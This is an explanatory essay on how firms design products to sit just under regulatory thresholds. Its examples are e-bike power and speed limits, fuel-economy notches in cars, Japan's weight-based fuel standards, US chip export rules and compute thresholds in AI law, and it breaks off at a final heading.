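# Boundary gaming in regulation tiered by capability: e-bikes, vehicles, chips and AI models

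## How capability thresholds sort products into tiers

Many laws regulate a product more heavily the more it can do. Legislators pick a measurable quantity, such as speed, weight or computing power, and set light requirements for products below a chosen value and heavy ones for products above it. European law, for example, treats an e-bike as a bicycle if its motor helps only while the rider pedals and stops helping at 25 km/h. Removing the speed limit makes it legally a motor vehicle, even though its frame, brakes and wheels are unchanged.

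The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 168/2013* (2013) governs two- and three-wheeled motor vehicles and quadricycles. It excludes pedal cycles with an auxiliary motor of at most 250 watts (W) of "maximum continuous rated power", provided the motor cuts out when the rider stops pedalling and its assistance falls gradually to zero before the bike reaches 25 km/h. These bikes, often called pedelecs, need no official design approval before sale. According to *Questions about e-bikes/EPACS*, from the German bicycle industry association ZIV, riders don't have to have insurance or wear a helmet, and they can use cycle paths and forest tracks. All these advantages are lost if someone raises the assisted speed. The rider of a tuned e-bike in Germany needs an operating licence, a driving licence, insurance and a helmet, and can face criminal charges for riding without the driving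 licence or the insurance (ZIV, 2025).

A tier is a legal class of products or developers with its own set of duties. A threshold is the value at which a product passes from a lighter tier to a heavier one. For the designer, the same value is a capability cap, the most capability a product may have and still stay in the lighter tier. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the risk it is meant to address. E-bike rules, for example, are meant to address the risk of injury, but they use motor power and assisted speed because the chance of injury can't be measured directly from the machine. A limiter is a part or piece of software that holds a product below what its hardware could do, such as the cutoff that stops an e-bike's motor from assisting at 25 km/h.

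Regulations often set several tiers, one above another. The European Parliament and Council placed a "powered cycle" class directly above the bicycle, for cycles with motors of up to 1,000 W that must still cut out at 25 km/h. This class is part of the wider moped class, which allows up to 45 km/h and 4,000 W. A pedal-assisted cycle with a 500 W motor therefore falls under the vehicle rules even if it goes no faster than one with a 250 W motor.

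### Measuring AI models and chips

For AI models, the usual proxy for capability is training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform to train the model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled.

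*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP, the main threshold in EU law, would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,000 running for a year. The threshold in two American state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

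Most of this arithmetic goes into one long first training run on a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it usually takes much less compute. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the compute of the first run, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's ability without a repeat of that model's training. Inference compute is the operations a trained model uses to answer or act. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

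US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992.

| Regime | Proxy and threshold | What the heavier tier brings | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU pedelecs | 25 km/h assisted speed; 250 W continuous rated power | Design approval; licence and insurance under national law | In force; Commission has announced a revision |
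| Weight- and use-based vehicle classes | Vehicle weight, or intended use | Different safety, emissions or tax rules | In force; limits vary by country |
| US chip export limits | TPP, along with other chip measures | Export licence for certain destinations | Began October 2022; revised several times since |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
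| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Transparency reports, incident reports, published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two thresholds as California | Similar duties, plus registration | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model that generates language, images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train normally counts as "general-purpose", and its provider must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes "systemic risk" and the duties in the table apply. California and New York combine two proxies, training compute and revenue. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, anyone who trains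 a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report, but only those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must write and follow a public safety framework.

### Why legislators settle for a proxy

Testing each product for danger would be more accurate but much slower. Training compute takes little effort to calculate. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that outsiders such as the companies renting out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. A model's actual capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. They cannot examine every model on the European market in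 depth, so the regulator needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine closely.

Numerical thresholds also let companies predict which tier a product will fall into. A bicycle maker knows this at the design stage, and an AI developer knows it when planning a training run.

Another reason for tiers is to spare small actors. Compute costs money, so a high compute threshold mostly catches organisations that can afford compliance staff. The $500 million revenue test in the American laws does this more directly, and New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. On the roads, the light tier spares ordinary riders. *European Cycling Industries calls for EU-wide action against illegal and non-compliant e-bikes* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Germany now has more than 17 million e-bikes in circulation. The number would probably be far lower if each one needed insurance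 and a licence.

### When the proxy and the risk come apart

A threshold on a proxy can catch harmless products above the line and miss dangerous ones below it. Critics have made both complaints about the 250 W limit. Roetynck, who lobbied for the trade group ETRA while the EU was preparing the Regulation, argued that safety depends on speed and not power, so any pedal-assisted cycle that stops helping at 25 km/h should have been exempt whatever its motor. ZIV worries instead about powerful vehicles that meet the limit. The 250 W figure describes the power a motor can sustain without overheating, and the same motor can deliver a good deal more in bursts. ZIV says this has led to a growing grey area of heavy, powerful vehicles that are formally bicycles but technically closer to mopeds. It wants additional limits on weight, on the ratio of motor power to pedal power, and on maximum power at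 the wheel (750 W).

Both can be right, because neither the power rating nor the speed limit accounts for everything that hurts people. The *Policy Statement* from APBP, an American association of pedestrian and bicycle professionals, states that speed and mass together make conflicts more likely and crashes worse, but the EU definition of a pedelec contains no weight limit.

With AI the gap also widens over time, so a fixed threshold leaves increasingly capable models in the lighter tier. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a run just under 10^25 FLOP would match the capability of a model that had needed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP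 at the start, which is above both the American and European thresholds.

Heim and Koessler accept this and conclude that compute should serve as a first filter, with closer evaluation deciding what safety measures a model needs. The AI Act partly follows that logic. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have capabilities that pose systemic risk. Its provider may argue that it lacks them, and the Commission may designate a model below the line as carrying systemic risk. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and people disagree about the direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but they also bring smaller developers over the line, which is a reason to raise it. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold outdated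 and wanted it higher (Euronews, 2025). As of 27 July 2026, the provision still had the original figure.

Errors of this kind cost more now that the Commission can penalise providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A firm near the line therefore has a large financial stake in which side it falls on.

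### Avoidance, evasion and real improvement

Boundary gaming means changing a product, its label or its measured value to land in a lighter tier without a matching fall in risk. A firm that reaches the lighter tier by making a less dangerous product is not gaming the rule, even if it only wanted to save on paperwork, because reducing danger is the rule's purpose. For example, an e-bike manufacturer might replace a faster model with one whose motor actually stops assisting at 25 km/h, which makes the bike slower. Similarly, a developer that trains a smaller AI model to stay under 10^25 FLOP will generally end up with a weaker one. Heim and Koessler argue, in defence of compute thresholds, that cutting compute reduces capability, and therefore risk, when the architecture and training method are held fixed.

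Where risk does not fall along with the number, it matters whether the firm or user has broken the rule. Avoidance stays within the letter of the rule. CONEBI (2025), a position paper from the European bicycle industry's confederation, describes it in a heading as e-bikes not complying with the "spirit" of EU standards and regulations. The moped-like bicycles that trouble ZIV are an example, since they meet every criterion in the Regulation. Evasion breaks the rule and relies on not being caught. Someone who tunes an e-bike and rides it on a public road in Germany is evading the law, and ZIV concedes that the existing ban is hard to enforce.

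It is harder to say whether sellers of tuning kits are avoiding the rules or evading them. German retailers who sell or install the kits risk prosecution for aiding an offence, yet ZIV wants an explicit ban on advertising and selling them, as France already has. Jenkins reports that in September 2026 the industry body European Cycling Industries was asking for an EU-wide ban. The distinction matters because inspectors can use detection and penalties against evasion, but avoidance is lawful and can be stopped only by changing the rule.

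Improvements in training methods fit neither category well. A laboratory that finds a more efficient method gets a more capable model for the same FLOP count, and may not have been thinking about the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe this as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. That seems fair to the laboratory, but the regulator still has a more dangerous model in the lighter tier.

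### Five responses to a threshold

Makers and users respond to thresholds in five main ways. The most direct is designing to the threshold, which means choosing specifications that put a product's measured value just inside the more lightly regulated tier. A chip maker can do this with a limit on total processing performance (TPP).

A maker can sometimes move a product into a different class without changing its capability, by altering another feature on which the classification depends, such as weight or stated purpose. Purpose can determine whether a regulation applies at all. Regulation 168/2013, for example, does not apply to vehicles intended exclusively for competition or primarily for off-road use.

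Limiters are usually removed after sale, often by the buyer. For vehicles, this is called derestriction, which also includes feeding the limiter false signals. AI models have a rough counterpart to limiters in their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or fail at dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what others do to the safeguards in their own copies.

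A rule that counts training operations may also miss much of the capability a model gains from distillation, more inference compute, or cheap improvements after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these post-training improvements can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The remaining response is splitting, or structuring, which means breaking one reportable activity into pieces that each fall below the threshold. The term "structuring" is familiar from banking, where customers break up a large cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit. The California and New York laws guard against one version of this by adding the compute of later modifications to that of the original training run.

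## Why products crowd just below a threshold

A firm benefits from designing to a threshold when the duties above it would cost more than the capability the firm gives up by staying below. Economists call such a threshold a notch, because a tiny change there causes a sudden jump in cost or duty, whereas an ordinary tax rises gradually. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP takes on all the systemic-risk duties, while one that stops at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP normally takes on none. If enough firms near the line stay on its favourable side, the result is bunching, an unusual number of products just on that side.

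### A model of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer's profit from training a model with compute c is

a ln(c) − kc

Here k is the price of a unit of compute, and a measures how much the developer earns from a more capable model. The natural logarithm, ln, gives compute diminishing returns, because each doubling adds the same amount to the model's value (about 0.69a) but costs twice as much as the one before. Without a rule, the developer adds compute until one more unit earns only what it costs, which happens when a/c = k. The developer's preferred level is therefore c* = a/k.

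Now suppose a law imposes a fixed cost F on anyone who trains above a threshold T. A developer whose preferred level, c*, is below T carries on as before. If c* is above T, the developer's best choice is either to pay F and train at c* or to stop at exactly T. It has no reason to stop between T and c*, because it would have to pay F anyway.

If it stops at T, it loses a ln(c*/T) in value and saves k(c* − T) on compute. Since k = a/c*, the saving equals a(1 − T/c*). The developer therefore drops to T when

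a[ln(c*/T) − (1 − T/c*)] < F

Take a = $100 million and F = $20 million. Both figures are illustrative and describe no real company.

| Preferred compute | Loss from stopping at T | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1T | $0.4 million | Stop at T |
| 1.5T | $7 million | Stop at T |
| 2T | $19 million | Stop at T, narrowly |
| 3T | $43 million | Cross and pay $20 million |
| 10T | $140 million | Cross and pay $20 million |

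The break-even point is just above 2T. Every developer that would have chosen a level between T and about 2T chooses T instead, so the model predicts a spike at the threshold and a gap above it.

The losses near the top of the table are small because a developer at its preferred level barely breaks even on the last units of compute, so giving them up costs it little. Even cheap duties therefore keep some developers from crossing the threshold. If F were only $5 million, developers that preferred levels up to 1.4T would still stop at T.

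### Marginal firms and leaders

The developer that prefers 10T pays its $20 million and trains the model it had planned, while the one that prefers 1.5T cuts its compute by a third. Thresholds change the choices of firms that would have landed a little above the line much more than those of leaders. Heavy duties will therefore mostly fail to slow the most powerful developers, although they may still make those developers more careful.

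This doesn't depend much on how the example is set up. The example gives every developer the same a, so a developer who wants more compute must be paying less per unit. Suppose instead that they all pay the same price, with a run at T costing $100 million, and that the leaders want more compute because they earn more from capability. Then the developer that prefers 10T would lose $1.4 billion by stopping at T, and the break-even point would fall to about 1.7T.

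Bunching may also be temporary. If the price of compute halves, a developer that preferred 1.5T now prefers 3T. Stopping at T would cost it $43 million, so it crosses the threshold, and its next model goes straight from T to 3T.

Firms held back by a size threshold can grow substantially once it is raised. Pakistan raised the turnover at which firms must register for value added tax from 5 million to 10 million rupees. In *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow firms whose growth the old threshold had constrained. Relative to comparison firms, their revenue rose by about 38% (32 log points) and their gross profits by about 14% (13 log points).

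Stopping at the threshold T is boundary gaming only if the developer makes up the lost capability in ways the rule doesn't count. When these substitutes are cheap, developers also lose less by stopping, so those with more ambitious plans will find it worthwhile to stay at T.

### How economists measure bunching

Economists can't observe what a firm would have built without the rule, so they estimate it from firms that the threshold doesn't affect. They sort products into narrow bins by the regulated quantity, such as weight, and count the products in each bin. Then they fit a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold, to estimate the distribution that would have existed without the rule. The excess is the number of products on the favourable side of the threshold beyond what the curve predicts, and the gap is the shortfall on the other side.

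The excess of products just below the threshold should roughly match the gap above it, because the extra products would otherwise have been above the threshold. If the two don't match, something other than the rule may be affecting where products fall, or the researcher may have drawn the curve badly.

Clusters at round numbers are often mistaken for responses to a rule. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, Dube, Manning and Naidu (2020) found that hourly wages cluster at round figures even in administrative data, where careless reporting by workers can't be the cause. They also varied the pay for an identical task on Amazon's online labour market and found no sudden jump in the number of willing workers at a round figure. Employers seem to choose round wages even though they gain nothing by it. When a legal threshold is a round number, it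 is therefore harder to tell whether a cluster there is a response to the law. Researchers can check for similar clusters at round numbers where no rule applies.

Some firms can't adjust to a threshold, or don't notice that they should, which makes the response look weaker than it is. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) estimates the share of taxpayers who don't adjust, using data from Pakistan, where crossing an income threshold raises the average tax rate at once. Just above such a threshold there is often a range of incomes that no one should choose, because they would be better off earning less. If everyone adjusted, that range would be empty. If it still contains 40% of the taxpayers who would be expected there without the jump in tax, then roughly 40% of people near the threshold are stuck, and the visible bunching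 comes from the other 60%.

Slow adjustment can also mislead in the opposite direction, by leaving a cluster in place after its cause has gone. Gelber, Jones and Sacks (2013), in *Earnings Adjustment Frictions*, examined a US Social Security rule that reduces benefits for people who earn above a set amount. Using a 1% sample of earnings histories from 1983 to 1999, they found that people still bunched at that amount after the rule stopped applying to them. A researcher who looked only at the later years could have attributed the cluster to a rule then in force.

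All of this needs many observations. A car market with more than a thousand versions on sale each year provides them, but far fewer AI models are near any compute threshold.

### Cars tuned to fuel-tax thresholds

American and Canadian fuel policies set thresholds at which a small difference in fuel economy changed a car's tax or rebate by hundreds of dollars. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, passed in 1978, applies to cars with low fuel economy, and the amount depends on which band a car's rating falls into. According to R&D World, a car rated at 18.5 miles per gallon (mpg) was taxed $2,100, and one rated at 18.4 mpg was taxed $2,600. Canada's "feebate" programme of 2007 combined taxes on inefficient cars with rebates for efficient ones. A car that achieved 43 mpg earned a rebate of $2,000, compared with $1,500 for one at 42 mpg.

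Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that car makers adjusted fuel economy ratings precisely so that their cars just qualified for better treatment. More cars than expected had ratings just on the favourable side of a threshold, and they outnumbered those just on the other side. An earlier version of the paper reported this for both Canadian and American thresholds.

The adjustments are usually small. A maker can recalibrate the engine, fit different tyres, use low-friction lubricants or slightly change the car's shape. Slemrod told R&D World that car makers are reluctant to discuss the practice, but that people who had worked for them and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that it happens. It is legal, so it is avoidance at most, and it may not even be that, because a recalibrated engine can really burn less fuel.

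The tax can heavily reward a very small fuel saving. If a car covers 12,000 miles a year for 13 years, raising its fuel economy from 18.4 to 18.5 mpg saves about 46 gallons of petrol. To avoid the extra $500 of tax, it would be worth spending up to about $11 per gallon saved. A maker with a car in the middle of a tax band would save no tax by making the same improvement. The notch therefore concentrates engineering effort on the few cars where a tenth of a mile per gallon changes the tax, even if saving fuel in other cars would be far cheaper. The incentive also grows with sales, because the maker pays for a redesign once but saves the tax on every car. For a model that sells 20,000 a year, the improvement would save $10 million a year in tax.

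Sallee and Slemrod also found bunching where no tax changed. US law requires new cars to carry a label with their fuel economy rounded to a whole number, so a car at 22.5 mpg can display 23, while one at 22.4 must display 22. Car makers tuned their cars to reach the higher number. Even light-touch regulation that only determines what the public sees can therefore lead companies to design products around its thresholds.

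### Japanese cars and the weight steps

In these North American examples, the maker at least had to improve the quantity that the government cared about. Japan's fuel economy standards let car makers reach an easier target by adding weight instead. Since 1979 each car's target has depended on its weight, falling in steps as the car gets heavier. Under the schedule in force until 2010, a car just short of 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre. At 1,520 kg the target dropped to 10.5, so a few extra kilograms could cut the requirement by almost a fifth. Any bunching should therefore appear just above each threshold, where the target is easier.

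Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used these steps to measure how much weight the rule had added to Japanese cars. Their working paper describes the method in detail. Ito and Sallee (2014), in the draft of *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, took data from the Japanese transport ministry on every new vehicle model sold from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,200 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the versions into bins 10 kg wide and fitted this equation to the number in each bin:

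n_j = β_0 + β_1 w_j + ... + β_7 w_j^7 + γ_k d_k + error

Here n_j is the number of versions in bin j and w_j is the bin's weight. The terms in powers of weight make up the smooth curve. The term d_k equals one in the bin at threshold k and zero elsewhere, so the cars at the thresholds don't influence the curve, and γ_k is a first estimate of the excess at that threshold.

That first estimate is too high because the curve is fitted to depleted bins. If a maker adds 50 kg to a car to reach a threshold, the car is missing from its original bin, which makes the fitted curve too low. Ito and Sallee corrected for this by raising the curve below each threshold until the total number of cars under it matched the actual total. They assumed that every shifted car came from the weight step immediately below. If some cars moved further, the estimated weight gain is too low.

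The draft reports 3.75 times as many versions at the 1,520 kg threshold as the smooth curve predicts, an excess of 285 versions from 2001 to 2008. The affected cars had gained about 115 kg on average. At 2,020 kg there were more than eight times as many versions as expected. There was no clear gap below the thresholds because the shifted cars had come from across the whole of each step, which spread the shortfall thinly.

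When Japan introduced a new schedule with more and narrower steps in 2009, the clusters shifted to the new thresholds, which is the best evidence that the rule caused them. If engineers or buyers had just preferred particular weights, the clusters would not have moved. A preference for round numbers is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the thresholds were at unremarkable figures such as 1,270 or 1,430 kg.

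*Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports the published article's overall finding that makers had increased the weight of 10% of Japanese vehicles, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so the added weight worked against the purpose of the standard.

It also made the roads more dangerous, because a heavier car protects its own occupants but is more likely to kill people outside it. Ito and Sallee combined their estimate with American research on vehicle weight and deaths, and calculated that an extra 110 kg raises the probability that a car is involved in a fatality during its lifetime by about 0.02 percentage points. At $9.3 million per death, that is roughly $2,000 for each heavier car. Japan buys about 5 million new cars a year, and if the rule makes 10% of them heavier, the annual cost is about $1 billion.

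The $1 billion is a rough estimate. Ito and Sallee counted versions of cars and had no matching sales figures, so the 10% is a share of the versions on offer. The calculation assumes those versions sell as well as the rest. It also applies an American relationship between weight and deaths to Japanese roads.

### When the target depends on another attribute

Japan's standard is attribute-based regulation, in which the requirement for one characteristic depends on a second characteristic that the regulator isn't trying to change. Here fuel economy is the target and weight is the attribute. In general form, a car with weight w must have a fuel economy of at least σ(w) + κ, where κ sets the overall strictness and σ describes how the requirement changes with weight. In Japan, σ falls as w rises.

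A fuel-economy target that falls with weight amounts to a hidden subsidy for weight. Suppose that meeting one more unit of fuel economy costs a maker λ. If an extra kilogram lowers the requirement by some fraction of a unit, that kilogram is worth the same fraction of λ to the maker, whether or not any buyer wants it. Ito and Sallee show that the resulting waste grows roughly with the square of the subsidy, so making the target fall twice as steeply with weight causes about four times the waste. The waste is also larger when makers can change weight more easily.

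In 2009 Japan introduced a subsidy for buyers of car models that met a new fuel-economy target for their weight. It was worth about $1,000, or $700 for the very small vehicles known as kei-cars. A maker could qualify a model by improving its fuel economy, adding enough weight to reach an easier target, or both. Ito and Sallee matched 675 versions sold in both 2008 and 2012. Most of the larger cars that gained the subsidy had become more efficient and heavier, while most of the kei-cars that gained it had become more efficient and slightly lighter. The target hardly changes with weight in the kei-car range, so extra weight would have done little to help them qualify. However, kei-car buyers may also care more about fuel economy, and some kei-cars did bunch at the small steps in the target within their range.

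Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the clusters, but makers would still gain by adding weight. In the United States, the fuel-economy target falls gradually as a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four tyres, increases. Ito argues in his University of Chicago account that this gives American makers an incentive to enlarge their vehicles, much as Japan's rules gave makers an incentive to add weight. Without steps, the distortion is much harder to separate from ordinary demand for bigger cars, which is why he and Sallee studied Japan. A regulator who finds no bunching under a smooth rule therefore can't conclude that firms aren't changing their products to get an easier target.

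Many exemptions for small firms work the same way, with size as the attribute. Ito and Sallee cite research by Sneeringer and Key that found American livestock farms shrinking to stay below an environmental threshold. But Ito and Sallee also cite Becker and Henderson, who found no evidence that firms stayed small to escape air pollution rules, though firms did move to counties with looser ones.

### When such a rule is still worth having

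Replacing the weight adjustment with one flat standard for every car could make matters worse. Many small cars would already comply, so their makers would do nothing, while makers of large cars would have to pay heavily for the last improvements. Fuel savings would then come from the cars where they cost most. An easier target for heavy cars spreads the effort more evenly, and this can be worth some distortion in weight.

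Ito and Sallee simulated policies that all achieved the same average improvement in fuel economy and compared their costs. High reports the ranking from the published study. The weight-based standard cost less than a flat standard alone, but twice as much as a flat standard with credit trading. With trading, makers that beat the standard sell credits to those that fall short. This shifts the effort to the makers that can improve fuel economy most cheaply, and gives no one a reason to add weight. Ito and Sallee assumed that no models leave the market and that buyers' tastes stay the same, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the exact ratio.

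If trading is impossible, Ito and Sallee prove that the best rule normally depends on the attribute, provided the attribute helps predict which products are expensive to make compliant. The regulator still shouldn't fully equalise everyone's costs, because a steeper slope causes more distortion. Officials in the United States and Japan drew their slopes to fit the existing relationship between size and fuel economy, which would be best only if makers couldn't change the size of their cars.

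Uncertainty about demand is another reason to keep some adjustment for size. If petrol becomes cheap and buyers turn to larger cars, a flat standard becomes much more expensive to meet, while a size-based one loosens automatically. *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Kellogg, 2019) shows that basing a standard partly on an attribute such as size can therefore always beat a flat standard on average, as long as each additional unit of emissions does about the same harm. But for cars, Kellogg finds that the best amount of adjustment is probably small compared with current policy.

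The $500 million revenue test in the California and New York AI laws is also an attribute-based rule, since revenue isn't the danger the laws address. Credit trading, the usual alternative, suits fuel because a litre saved in one car makes up for a litre burned in another, but it would not suit safety duties, because a thorough evaluation of one AI model does not make a different, untested model safer. Exempting smaller developers is therefore easier to defend than giving heavy cars an easier fuel target, but it still gives a company with revenue close to $500 million a reason to keep its measured revenue below that threshold.

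## Chips designed to sit just under export limits

Ordinary computers exceeded American export limits long before anyone sold AI chips. In the 1990s the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to sell the faster ones to certain countries. In January 1996 it lifted that requirement for most exports of up to 2,000 MTOPS. As commercial machines got faster, the government kept raising the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, records that in January 2002 the threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia rose from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the administration expected machines with up to 32 Intel processors to become widely available that year. The auditors thought this a poor justification for the increase.

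GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the system for controlling computer exports was ineffective because it controlled individual machines. A buyer could link many weaker, uncontrolled computers and get more combined performance than the limit allowed. AI developers now link thousands of chips in the same way for a single training run.

### The bandwidth test, the A800 and the H800

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted AI chips based on both their arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two thresholds. The first was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), totalled across all its connections in both directions. The second was a score of 4,800 on the measure of arithmetic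 performance that the Bureau later named total processing performance (TPP).

Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, so it only just met both conditions. A month after the rule came out, Chinese computer sellers were advertising a replacement, the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that the A800's transfer rate was 400 GB/s. An analyst told Reuters that it looked like a repackaged A100. Nvidia had reason to move fast, since it had estimated that the limits could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter.

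The slower links reduced performance modestly. Suppose a training run spends a fifth of its time moving data between chips. At two-thirds of the transfer rate, that part takes 50% longer, so the whole run takes 10% longer. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is being transferred.

In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the modified version. The H800's chip-to-chip rate was about half the H100's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*. But it kept the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, about 990 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the figure in the rule. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions,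 so a chip with slow links was exempt at any speed. Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a licence, although it did arithmetic about three times as fast as the restricted A100.

Designing to a threshold is also unusually easy to see in these chips. Nvidia sold the unrestricted versions in other countries at the same time, so nobody had to estimate what it would have built without the rule.

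### Performance density and the H20, L20 and L2

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as capable of training AI models as the controlled ones. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the bandwidth test, so any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the bandwidth limit.

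The Bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using many smaller chips, the problem the auditors had described in 2000. Several small chips are a practical substitute for one big chip if their density is high, because they do a lot of arithmetic with little silicon. A large cluster of low-density chips is expensive because it needs more silicon to do the same work.

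Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several ways of calculating performance, so the Bureau fixed the method:

- The peak speed that the manufacturer advertises is the one that counts.
- If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP applies.
- Many chips run faster on "sparse" data, in which they can skip the zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary "dense" speed.
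- Only logic silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts as area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap older silicon.

These details leave a maker little room to change the measured value without changing the chip. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the cutoffs created three tiers for exports to China.

| Requirement for China under the 2023 rule | TPP | Performance density |
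|---|---|---|
| Licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to the Bureau | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to the Bureau | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |
| Neither | Anything else | Anything else |

Exporters of chips in the middle tier had to notify the Bureau and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they could ship without a licence. CSET notes that the new cutoffs covered powerful gaming chips and slower data-centre chips as well as the chips that developers use to train the most advanced models.

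The Bureau announced the rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that by 9 November Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. They described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). Each of the three chips sits just under a different cutoff.

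| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Cutoff just above it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2 | 2.2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

With a density of 2.9, the H20 would have entered the notification tier at a TPP of 2,400. The L20's TPP is well below 2,400 but above 1,600, so it stays out of the tier only because its density is under 3.2. The L2's density is far above 3.2, but that limit doesn't apply because its TPP is below 1,600. None of the three chips was therefore subject to even the notification requirement.

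Dividing TPP by performance density gives each chip's area. The H20's is about 815 square millimetres, roughly the same as the H100's. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, describes the H20 as a downgraded chip of the H100's generation, Hopper, that Nvidia designed to comply with the thresholds. Its TPP is only 15% of the H100's.

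The H20's large area helped it pass. At a TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2. Area works rather like weight in Japan's fuel economy standards, which set easier targets for heavier cars. But a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would have needed more than 1,500 square millimetres to avoid the notification tier, nearly twice the area of the H20. In practice, this made 2,400 the capability cap for a single large chip.

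### Limits that software cannot lift

The 2022 rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate. An A100 with its links slowed by software would still have needed a licence if a later update could have restored their speed. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

The limit on an A800 is much harder to undo after sale than the limiter on an e-bike, which the owner may be able to remove. The chip's buyer can still compensate by buying more chips or writing software that moves less data between them. A hardware limit therefore keeps each chip's measured value fixed, but the capability of the whole cluster can still grow.

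In 2023 the Bureau invited proposals for chips that would work normally in small groups but couldn't join the very large clusters used to train the most capable models. Such chips could be exempt from the controls. In the Bureau's example, a set of up to 256 AI chips would communicate freely among themselves, but traffic leaving the set would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in a tamperproof part of the silicon. The limit would be only as effective as its resistance to tampering, and the Bureau asked specifically for designs that would be difficult to circumvent.

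### The memory bandwidth that nobody counted

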